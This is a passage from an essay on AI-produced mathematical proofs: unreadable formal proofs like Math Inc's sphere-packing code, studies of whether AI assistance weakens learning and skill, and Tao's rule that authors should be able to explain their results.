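Viazovska's theorem is also the subject of the best-known complaint about unreadable formal proofs. The densest sphere packing in eight dimensions fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown years earlier that a function with certain properties would prove that no packing is denser, and Viazovska found that function in a paper of just over twenty pages.

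A group of mathematicians had been working for several years to formalise Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing proof in Lean. In early 2026 the start-up Math Inc announced that its AI had formalised the proofs for both 8 and 24 dimensions. Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the company built on the group's ideas, went silent, and then presented about 200,000 lines of code. People who work on formal mathematics were furious.

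David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, explains why. Lean code is useful to others if it has a good interface, meaning general definitions and theorems that they can apply without reading the proofs behind them. Viazovska's function is made from modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions that appear throughout number theory. A general library for modular forms will help with many later proofs, whereas code that proves only the facts needed for this function may have to be rewritten. Bessis found no intelligible interface in Math Inc's code and thought nobody sensible would add it to Mathlib. He quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who says that turning a one-off formalisation into library code is extremely difficult and can change even the definitions and the statement.

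Bessis also argues that Math Inc had taken the credit for being first, so nobody would get much recognition for cleaning up. Patrick Massot, an expert on Lean, complained that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland", and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects. Bessis had seen the same thing happen without AI. He thinks his best theorem is one he added at the last minute to the final slide of a talk. He left academia without writing up the proof, and thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone else's reason to write it up.

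Math Inc could fairly answer that it stopped nobody from writing a better version, and that a complete proof is a helpful starting point. But its certificate added less than Alpöge's. Mathematicians already accepted Viazovska's theorem and understood her proof, so in formalising it they hoped mainly to gain the reusable library.

Bessis predicts that formal mathematics will split into an intelligible layer, Mathlib, and "Mathslop", a store of results that people know to be correct through proofs nobody has understood. He accepts that Mathslop may be valuable. In April he imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis within a year in two million lines of Lean, though he didn't expect exactly that to happen. The proof took seven months and was more than eight times as long.

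A more hopeful post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The fall of the theorem economy*, suggests training AI systems to prefer simple solutions or to begin with general insights that apply to other problems. If this works, Mathslop may be temporary.

### What a stored formal proof preserves

In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton doubt that stored proofs preserve much of value. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted only when people read, criticise and use it. They now describe OpenAI's October papers as "dead logical artifacts" and argue that flooding the literature with them uses up the limited attention mathematics depends on.

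"Dead" is too strong a word for a complete formal proof. Anyone can look up which lemmas a theorem uses, and people or AI systems can shorten the proof or try to explain it, as Rubinstein has done with the Riemann code. Formal proofs would also have prevented two of the losses described above. If mathematicians had formalised the work on finite simple groups as they went, the missing case would have appeared as a `sorry` in 1983. The Italian geometers' successors would have known from the start which theorems they could trust. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) therefore hope that mathematicians will use AI to repair and formalise the existing literature.

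The code still leaves out much of what its author knew, or would have learned by finding the proof without AI. A post in the Lean community's chat archive observes that some of the insight people gain during research shows in how they write, for instance in the order of the argument or a change of notation. A machine-made proof can pass every test and contain none of this insight. It also usually omits the approaches that failed, which are often what a newcomer most needs to know. The Italian geometers' display cases would have been just as hard to recover from a file of valid deductions.

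Code also needs maintenance. When Lean moved from version 3 to version 4, volunteers had to convert about a million lines of Mathlib, a job they finished in 2023. They had good reason to, because many people used the library. A 200,000-line proof that nobody imports may stop compiling with current versions of Lean. People can preserve it by archiving the matching version of Lean with the files, and the kernel is small enough to rewrite if necessary.

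Suppose a mathematician opens such an archive in fifty years, when everyone who worked on the Riemann proof is gone. She can run the check again and be as sure of the theorem as people were in November 2026. But if she wants to adapt the proof to another problem, and no person or AI system can explain it, she will have to find the proof's new idea in the code herself.

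## Whether AI assistance makes understanding more fragile

People lost cures and recited laws of physics they couldn't apply long before AI systems existed. AI assistance could make such failures more common by giving people answers without the work they used to learn from. It could also make them rarer, since a student can now ask an AI system about every step she doesn't follow. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on students, programmers and doctors.

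### Learning by doing the work

In 1978 the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave people pairs of related words to learn. Sometimes people read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Other times they saw only "rapid" and the letter f, and had to come up with the second word. They remembered the second word better when they had come up with it than when they had only read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect.

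The self-explanation effect concerns longer material. In 1994 Michelene Chi and her colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each line of a text about blood circulation to themselves as they read. Ten other students read the text twice without being asked to explain it. All of them took a test before and after, and the students who had explained the text improved more.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows what a passive reader can miss. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

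Most people can follow this in a minute, but some come away believing that the new number is always prime. It isn't, because

2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509.

A reader who asks why the proof mentions prime factors will probably avoid this mistake. If she also had to find the trick of adding one, she has a better chance of adapting it, for example to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. That proof uses four times the product of the listed primes, minus one, which always has a prime factor that leaves a remainder of 3 and isn't on the list.

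An AI system can supply both proofs at once and save her all this effort. She loses something only if the effort would have gone into what she wanted to learn. Multiplying the six primes by hand, for example, would not help her understand Euclid's proof better.

### Text that is too easy to read

People may also think they have understood an explanation because it is easy to read. In 2013 Shana Carpenter and her colleagues showed students a short video in which an instructor explained why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version she spoke smoothly and looked at the camera, and in the other she read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but they didn't.

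Something similar may happen with chatbots. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement with the material but did worse on a test than those who used traditional methods.

Tao warns that polishing a proof can also hide its difficult steps. He distinguishes "artificial" friction, such as typos and clumsy phrasing, from the "natural" friction that remains where the author struggled. He thinks that experts pass on much of their unwritten knowledge through natural friction, and that heavy AI polishing removes both kinds.

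The distinction matters because simply making a text harder to read doesn't seem to help. In 2011 psychologists reported that students learned more from material in an awkward typeface, but a 2018 meta-analysis of many such experiments found no overall benefit. Natural friction slows readers at the hard step, rather than equally throughout the text as an awkward typeface does. Tao's own evidence is his experience of struggling through Bourgain's papers, which is suggestive but comes from an unusually determined reader.

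AI-written proofs can also have too much friction in the wrong places. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, shares Tao's complaint that AI models dwell on elementary details, and finds that they hide the key point "in a turn of phrase". If this is the problem, an AI system could in principle learn to mark the difficult steps, which would make Tao's objection much weaker.

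### Practice with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known classroom experiment, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classrooms took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, they practised a maths topic and then took a test on it without help. Some practised on their own, some with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and others with a version that gave hints but didn't reveal the answer.

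KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those who worked alone, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who worked alone.

So the tutoring design removed the harm without improving what students could later do by themselves. A teacher who looked only at the practice problems would have judged both chatbots a great success. Students who used the ordinary chatbot were misled too, since they did not think they had learned less. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton she worried that people would use such tools as a crutch and never build the skills they need to use them well.

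The experiment applies only the last of the three tests for fragile knowledge, taking away the source. It covers one school and a few lessons, and the 2023 chatbot got only about half of the problems right. A modern system would make far fewer mistakes, but it would also give students less reason to think for themselves.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for an effect within minutes. They paid 354 Americans to solve 15 fraction problems online. The problems became harder, up to ones like

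(5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10).

About half of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They lost access without warning before the last three problems, and solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for participants who had worked alone. They also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

This comparison wasn't quite fair. The researchers left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the AI. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group probably kept more of its weakest members.

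Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people, who all took a short test before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance. In a third experiment, with 201 people answering questions about short texts, the gap was 76% against 89%, and this time the AI group skipped significantly more.

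The effect therefore seems real but smaller than the first experiment suggests. Liu and colleagues also took away the source, but their participants already knew how to do fractions and had not learned them from the AI. Payment did not depend on right answers, so part of the drop may have occurred because participants were unwilling to make an effort after ten minutes of being given answers. That unwillingness is different from fragile knowledge, but it could lead to it if people stop working at things they would otherwise have understood.

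Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because participants took all the tests immediately after losing access to the AI. The effect could be worse after a delay. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke found that students who reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practised recalling it, but less after a week.

### Asking for answers and asking for reasons

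In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same share as the control group.

This suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. But the participants chose whether and how to use the AI, and the 37 who reported not using it at all did best, solving 89%. The groups had scored about the same on the first test, but the people who chose not to use the AI may still have been more motivated.

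Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers all knew Python but had never used Trio. One of the two tasks was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

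The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions for the AI. The score gap was largest on quiz questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, so this result roughly fits the generation effect.

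Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens. Four people had the AI write all the code and pasted it in, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%. Two had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are too small to show which approach is best, but it is encouraging that the highest average came from people who had the AI write their code.

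Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Many participants were experienced programmers who were new to one particular tool, which makes the study more relevant to mathematicians than its subject suggests.

The quiz takes away the source, and its questions about errors slightly change the setting. But it came straight after the tasks, and Shen and Tamkin had told people to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. They expect a larger loss with AI agents, which can do a whole task without the user thinking of questions. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to readers treating the paper as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber (*How does AI impact skill formation?*).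 He is right at least about speed, since the study found no clear difference.

In the first trial run before their main study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. They switched to another recruiting platform and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their online control groups not to use AI, and some of those people may have ignored the request too.

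### Learning from summaries

In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In a typical experiment, participants learned about a subject such as growing vegetables, either from an AI system or by following links from an ordinary web search, and then wrote advice for a friend.

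People who had learned from AI wrote shorter and more generic advice than people who had used web search. This happened even when both groups had seen the same basic facts, so worse information can't fully explain the difference. In *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search*, Melumad attributes it to the ease of reading a finished summary. A web search requires people to open several pages, compare them and combine what they find.

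According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people in one experiment rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on AI less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Asking participants to write advice only loosely tests what they understand once the source is taken away. Someone who writes three sentences may know much more, and nobody asked follow-up questions. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice. Students preparing for an exam might read a summary more carefully.

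The experiments also suggest that fluent text does not always fool people. Melumad and Yun's participants and Shen and Tamkin's programmers felt that they had learned less with AI, though the Turkish students did not notice. People can apparently sometimes tell that they have skipped the work, which would make the problem easier to correct.

### AI tutors that improved learning

Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. In 2025 Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues at Harvard published a comparison of an AI tutor with a physics class taught by good modern methods. The 194 students each studied one topic with the tutor at home and another in class. Judging by tests before and after each lesson, they learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and they usually took less time.

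The instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to follow and told it to deal with one step at a time. Students could work at their own speed and ask about whatever confused them. They took the final tests without the tutor. The Turkish experiment also removed the source of help before testing, but had the opposite result. However, this experiment covered only two lessons and tested students soon after they had learned the material.

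At the Turkish school, a teacher covered the topic first, and the study then compared practice with an AI tutor to practice without one. The Harvard students used their tutor to learn the topic for the first time. An AI tutor may be more useful for a first explanation than for practice, where much of the benefit comes from struggling.

Even written solutions can help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people solved mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% in the ChatGPT group and 1.85% in the group without help. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was small enough to be due to chance. Someone who is stuck and gets no help doesn't learn much from the struggle, so a good explanation can easily do better.

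*The calculator analogy* summarises four 2025 meta-analyses of such studies and finds them generally positive, with moderate to large effects on achievement. But effects can vary widely between studies. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomised trials of AI learning aids, with 955 students, and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. Its estimate for a new study of this type ranged from a large harm to a very large benefit, and it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

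Knowing what separates the good results from the bad ones would help. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no statistically significant differences by subject, type of task, course length or version of the AI model. These may be the wrong categories. The experiments with programmers and fractions suggest sorting studies by whether students still have to work out the answer.

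The mixed evidence on novices therefore follows a fairly clear pattern. AI tends to harm their later performance when it does the practice for them, and can improve it when it explains something they would otherwise have found hard to learn. These studies mostly test for dependence on the AI. They provide much less evidence about whether a student can answer a reworded question or use an idea in a new context.

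### Doctors who already had the skill

AI may also weaken skills that people already have. Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some now use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and made it available only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months afterwards.

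The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, that rate was 22.4% on days when they worked without AI. A drop of this size could matter to patients, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers.

But the study was not a randomised experiment, and the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been less careful because they had more work. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani urged caution about blaming AI alone.

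In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Davy van de Sande and colleagues suggested that doctors may have reallocated their skills, and recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps, for instance, might give more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Budzyń and two colleagues responded to this and other letters by saying that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

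A newer study found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
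| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the doctors lost access to it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The experienced doctors' result would be surprising if regular AI use caused a lasting drop as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies measured different things.

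Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps people who expect help pay less attention on days without it, and recover once they know it has gone. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill. The Norwegian study has weaknesses too. It wasn't randomised either, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. They also had many months to improve through ordinary practice.

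In a study of only six people, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. That seems fair, especially now that the Norwegian result points the other way.

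In all these studies, people lose access to the source of help. But spotting polyps is largely a tacit skill, so a doctor's detection rate doesn't show whether using AI has made her understanding of the disease more fragile.

### What mathematicians report

Idrissi's account is useful because he uses AI for the kind of work in dispute. He asks models for references, explanations, counterexamples and proofs, and sees no good reason to let a machine prove a small lemma but not the main theorem. AI has also helped him return to ideas he had left in his notes for years.

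When a model produces a promising argument, he gives it to two or three other models and asks them to find mistakes. He doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models can make the same error. Then he reads the argument critically himself. He is happy for AI to suggest the key idea of a proof, but won't put his name on an argument just because it sounds convincing.

Idrissi has, in effect, replaced some of the work of finding a proof with looking for flaws in one. This is close to what the highest-scoring programmers did. He also writes that if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he wouldn't be satisfied until he understood why the answer was true.

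Another mathematician is less confident in the notes *AI-assisted research in mathematics*. The writer finds Gemini extremely useful for locating results in the literature and says it saves time, "maybe at the cost of weakening my own intuition and understanding". Mathematicians searching through papers for one theorem used to come across others.

Neither mathematician measured anything, and people are poor judges of how well they can explain something until they try. Idrissi had also learned to do research before these models existed. Someone who starts a doctorate using them today may not have the same habits or recognise when to doubt an argument.

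### An author with a finished proof

An author who receives a complete proof from AI may know her field very well and still be a beginner with that proof. She is probably closest to the experienced programmers who had never used Trio, and she is not much like a schoolchild practising fractions.

If so, an author who accepts the proof and moves on will understand it poorly, but she may understand it well if she questions the AI about each step. Receiving a finished proof therefore doesn't necessarily make her understanding fragile. The programmers also had only 35 minutes, whereas she can study the proof for months and try to work out the main steps herself before looking at them again.

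Alpöge guided Claude to the central idea of the Riemann proof before Claude outpaced him near the end. If the generation effect applies to research, he should find the earlier ideas easier to explain and adapt than the parts Claude supplied. Someone who got a result from a single prompt would not have this advantage.

The experiments may also make AI look worse than it is for an author in this position. Of the 26 programmers who worked without AI, 22 finished both tasks, and they learned by doing so. A mathematician who works on a famous problem without AI will usually end up with no proof. She may learn a lot from failing, but a proof from AI would give her something to study to learn why the theorem is true.

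The comparison is less favourable over a whole career. A mathematician who always receives finished proofs might gradually lose the ability to find or judge them. The closest evidence is the conflicting studies of doctors, but spotting a polyp takes a moment, and a doctor may get hundreds of chances to practise in a few months. A mathematician who stops working out proofs might notice the loss only years later, when she tries to explain one without help.

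## The rule that authors must be able to explain their result

Near the end of his August essay, Tao offers a rule of thumb with two parts. The first is that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they are able to give "a clear, expert-level talk" on it that is correct and properly credits the ideas in it. The second is that if nobody can properly explain a proof, people should regard it as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

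The claim about incompleteness applies only when nobody can explain the proof. If an outsider works out how to explain a proof that its authors still don't understand, the proof is no longer incomplete. The authors still should not publish it, because the claim about publishing depends on their own understanding.

Calling such a proof incomplete could mislead readers, because mathematicians normally use the word when a step is missing. A formal proof has every step, or the kernel would reject it. Tao presumably means that people still have work to do on the result, which is reasonable but gives no reason to doubt the theorem. A gap in a proof matters to everyone who uses the theorem, whereas a missing explanation matters only to people who want to learn from the proof or adapt it. Only the claim about publishing would change what people do.

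### The argument for the rule

Tao doesn't set out an argument for the rule, but his account of what mathematicians want from a solved problem suggests one with three premises:

1. Mathematicians publish results partly so that other people can understand them.
2. The authors are responsible for making that possible.
3. Being able to give a talk to experts is good evidence that they can do it.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) gives history that supports the premise about publication. In the 1500s Niccolò Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano how to solve cubic equations only after Cardano had sworn an oath. Isaac Newton sent Gottfried Leibniz part of his calculus as an anagram, which could later prove that Newton had known it but taught Leibniz nothing. Academies and journals changed this by giving credit to whoever printed a result first. From then on, a publication announced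 a result, identified who had found it and showed that they understood it. Nobody needed to separate these functions, because people could find a deep theorem only by understanding it.

This history explains why readers expect authors to understand their own papers. It doesn't show that a paper is worthless if it only announces a result. Newton's anagram hid his method, but anyone can download Alpöge's files and study them. The history does give journals a good reason to keep unexplained results apart from other papers, because otherwise readers could no longer assume that a paper's author can answer questions about it.

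Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, that anyone who proves a theorem takes on a responsibility to the field. At a minimum, authors have to explain what they did and say which steps are new. If an earlier paper explained an important idea badly, they should explain it better. Huiberts places this duty on authors because they have the chance to publish on the subject, and thinks that an expert who gets a result by prompting an AI system takes on the same duty.

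The rule makes sense for an expert working in her own field. It is less convincing for someone who knows little about the problem and got the proof from a single prompt, since a specialist who reads the proof could probably explain it better. But someone has to explain the proof, and if the person who takes credit for it doesn't, the work falls to referees and readers who never agreed to do it.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) also holds human authors alone responsible for the correctness of their arguments and for citing earlier work, whatever tools they use. A working group wrote it after a conference in Leiden, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Tao quotes it with approval just before he gives his own rule, but his rule goes further, because an author could meet her responsibility for correctness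 by having Lean check the proof, without understanding any of it. The declaration suggests that mathematical organisations might require "human descriptions of central arguments", but only as one of several options, which include formal verification and outside review before submission.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, come closer to Tao's view. They used ChatGPT to prove five new results about Banach spaces, central objects in analysis, and then checked and edited the proofs themselves. They conclude that authors should understand a result well enough to explain it, defend it and correct it. They compare an unexplained proof to AI-written software that anyone can read but nobody has ever understood, so nobody knows how to fix it when it breaks.

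The comparison works best for informal proofs. When OpenAI found the sign error in October, somebody had to work out which other papers depended on the faulty step. A theorem that several proof-checking kernels have accepted is much less likely to need correcting, so its author has less need to know how to correct it.

The remaining premise is that a talk is good evidence of understanding. Gamburd recounts a half-hour telephone call in which Tristan Buckmaster explained to Tao the main ideas of his work with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI and Lean, so the call shows that AI assistance need not stop authors from explaining their work. A good paper used to be similar evidence, but an AI system can now write one. In a conversation, an expert can interrupt and ask about a step that seems wrong. But experts can't confirm every detail of a long proof by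 listening for an hour, so a talk is better evidence that the speaker understands the proof than that the proof is correct.

### Ramanujan's formulas

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy a letter with about a hundred formulas and almost no proofs. Many of the formulas turned out to be right. If Hardy had insisted on an expert-level explanation of each one, mathematics would have lost a great deal.

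One of the formulas that Ramanujan could not prove leads to a surprising fact about sums. Take the number 6. There are three ways to write it as a sum in which any two terms differ by at least 2:

6, 5 + 1, 4 + 2.

There are also three ways to write it using only numbers that end in 1, 4, 6 or 9:

6, 4 + 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.

The two counts agree for every whole number. Hardy couldn't prove this either, nor could the colleagues he asked. Percy MacMahon printed the result in a book in 1916, noting that it held for every number up to 89 but that nobody had yet established it. The next year, looking through old journals, Ramanujan found a proof that L. J. Rogers had published in 1894. He then devised his own proof.

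Unlike Alpöge, who had a proof that he could not fully explain, Ramanujan had a feeling for why his formulas were true but no proofs. Mathematicians treated his formulas as conjectures until somebody proved them. They were right to, since his letter also included a formula for the number of primes below a given number, and he was wrong about how accurate it was.

So Ramanujan's example doesn't support accepting a formula without a proof. But it does show how much people can gain from seeing work that its author can't justify, if they know what is missing, as MacMahon's readers did.

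### Authors who understand only their own part

Hardly any of the mathematicians who proved the classification of finite simple groups could have given an expert-level talk on the whole proof. A rule that every author must be able to explain everything would prevent most large collaborations.

Tao refers to "the authors" in the plural, so a group can meet his requirement together. Timothy Gowers and eight co-authors wrote a paper explaining an AI proof in geometry, but Gowers says in the paper that he doesn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Several of his co-authors do, so an audience could get any question answered by asking the right person.

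It is harder to say why an AI system couldn't be the member of the group who answers questions. An author has the same gap in understanding whether they leave the number theory to a colleague or to Claude. The Leiden Declaration says that credit and responsibility belong only to people, which settles who must answer for a mistake but doesn't show that an audience would learn less from Claude. If AI systems learn to explain their proofs well and accurately, accountability will be the main reason to insist on a human speaker.

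### The cost of holding a result back

Suppose Alpöge had kept his proof to himself until he could explain it. If Aaronson is right that distilling the ideas will take years, number theorists would have spent those years trying to prove something that was already proved.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, makes a related argument in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI but refuse because they value the slow process of discovery. If mathematical problems matter to the public, he argues, anyone who wants to keep AI away from them has to say what the public gains from doing so. He is objecting to bans on AI, not to Tao's rule, and he assumes the AI produces a proof people can read. But the same argument applies to holding back a finished result.

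How much the rule would waste depends on what Tao means by publishing. If he means only journals, authors can still post their proofs online and very little is wasted, but the rule would not have affected Alpöge's release or OpenAI's. Tao probably does mean journals, since he lists a registry of formal proofs among the useful new projects at the end of his essay.

Releasing a result early can also waste people's work. According to Huiberts, some people had already used ChatGPT to find some of OpenAI's October results and were writing them up properly when the company posted its versions. They then had less to gain from finishing. She calls OpenAI's papers "exhaust fumes" from the company's internal testing. A field might get a better account of a minor result if the first person to find it waited before releasing it. For the Riemann hypothesis, on which many other theorems depend, waiting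 would have done far more harm.

### Whether the rule rewards concealment

Acuaviva and Acuaviva worry about what happens if mathematicians think less of a theorem because AI helped to prove it. AI use is hard to detect, so only people who admit it would lose credit. The temptation to hide it would be greatest early in a career, when one or two results can decide whether someone gets a job. Some mathematicians might also keep their best ideas away from AI, for fear that it would solve the problem and leave them with no credit. Acuaviva and Acuaviva would rather judge the theorem and its proof by the usual standards, and still require authors to disclose how they found them.

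Tao agrees about the danger. He writes that covert use of AI is a scenario to avoid "at all costs", and he says how he used AI in preparing his own essay. His rule also avoids much of the problem because it applies equally to every author. Authors must be able to give the talk whether or not they disclose using AI, so disclosure doesn't disadvantage those who can.

But the rule gives authors a reason to hide what they can't explain. Alpöge was open about how much of his proof he could not yet explain. Under a strict version of the rule, his openness could have prevented publication, while a more confident author might have passed by rehearsing an AI-written talk. If journals adopt the rule, they will need to make it safe for authors to say which parts they can't explain.

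### The unit-distance problem

The best argument against the rule is probably that other people can explain a proof after its authors release it. Two of OpenAI's results from 2026 show how well this works.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He got many such pairs from a square grid. Since 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Other choices of distance do even better, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0 the number of pairs is below

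n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough.

An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company announced the result on 20 May, according to the references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026). That same month, nine mathematicians from outside the company published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). It gives a version of the proof that they had digested, checked and somewhat simplified, which takes only a few pages, followed by comments from each of them.

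In Arul Shankar's short explanation, Erdős used more and more primes in one number system, the points of the grid, and the model's new idea was to keep the primes fixed and use larger and larger number systems. Will Sawin explains that people had missed this because replacing the grid with any other single number system gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggested that a larger system would help. He also found that one prime is enough, where the model had used many.

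The version in the paper gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n needs about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^ε reaches 2. People immediately began looking for a better exponent. Sawin wrote a separate paper on an explicit bound, and the day after the announcement someone asked on the website MathOverflow what the best exponent was. An answer appeared two days later.

This went quickly partly because OpenAI had asked for help. Two of its researchers asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine, to check the proof, and he writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument is so short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later formal proof, with 14,831 lines of Lean, that assumes two earlier theorems. So people had explained this proof before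 a program checked it, the opposite of what happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

Alon and colleagues did more than Tao's rule requires, since they explained the proof and improved it. OpenAI's own staff may or may not have been able to give an expert-level talk, but the company brought in people who could. That achieved most of what the rule is meant to achieve and caused at most a short delay.

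### The first explanations of the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes proof was a harder test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents produced it in 88 hours. OpenAI released it on 8 September with a Lean version. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is 166 pages long and includes a few pages on the physics and an outline of the proof, about eighteen pages long, to help readers. But two weeks later, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans".

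Some people were already using parts of it. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), also from September, restates the theorem and uses the proof's coordinates to reexamine an older solution of the same equations. But Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai have given the fullest explanation, in three papers written in less than three months.

The proof starts with a vortex that collapses towards a point, where the fluid's speed becomes infinite at time 1. This flow doesn't quite obey the Navier-Stokes equations. An outside force could make up the difference, but it would also become infinite, and the problem requires a smooth force. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) explain how to build the vortex and add a simpler model that makes its core easier to understand. They first posted this paper by the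 end of September.

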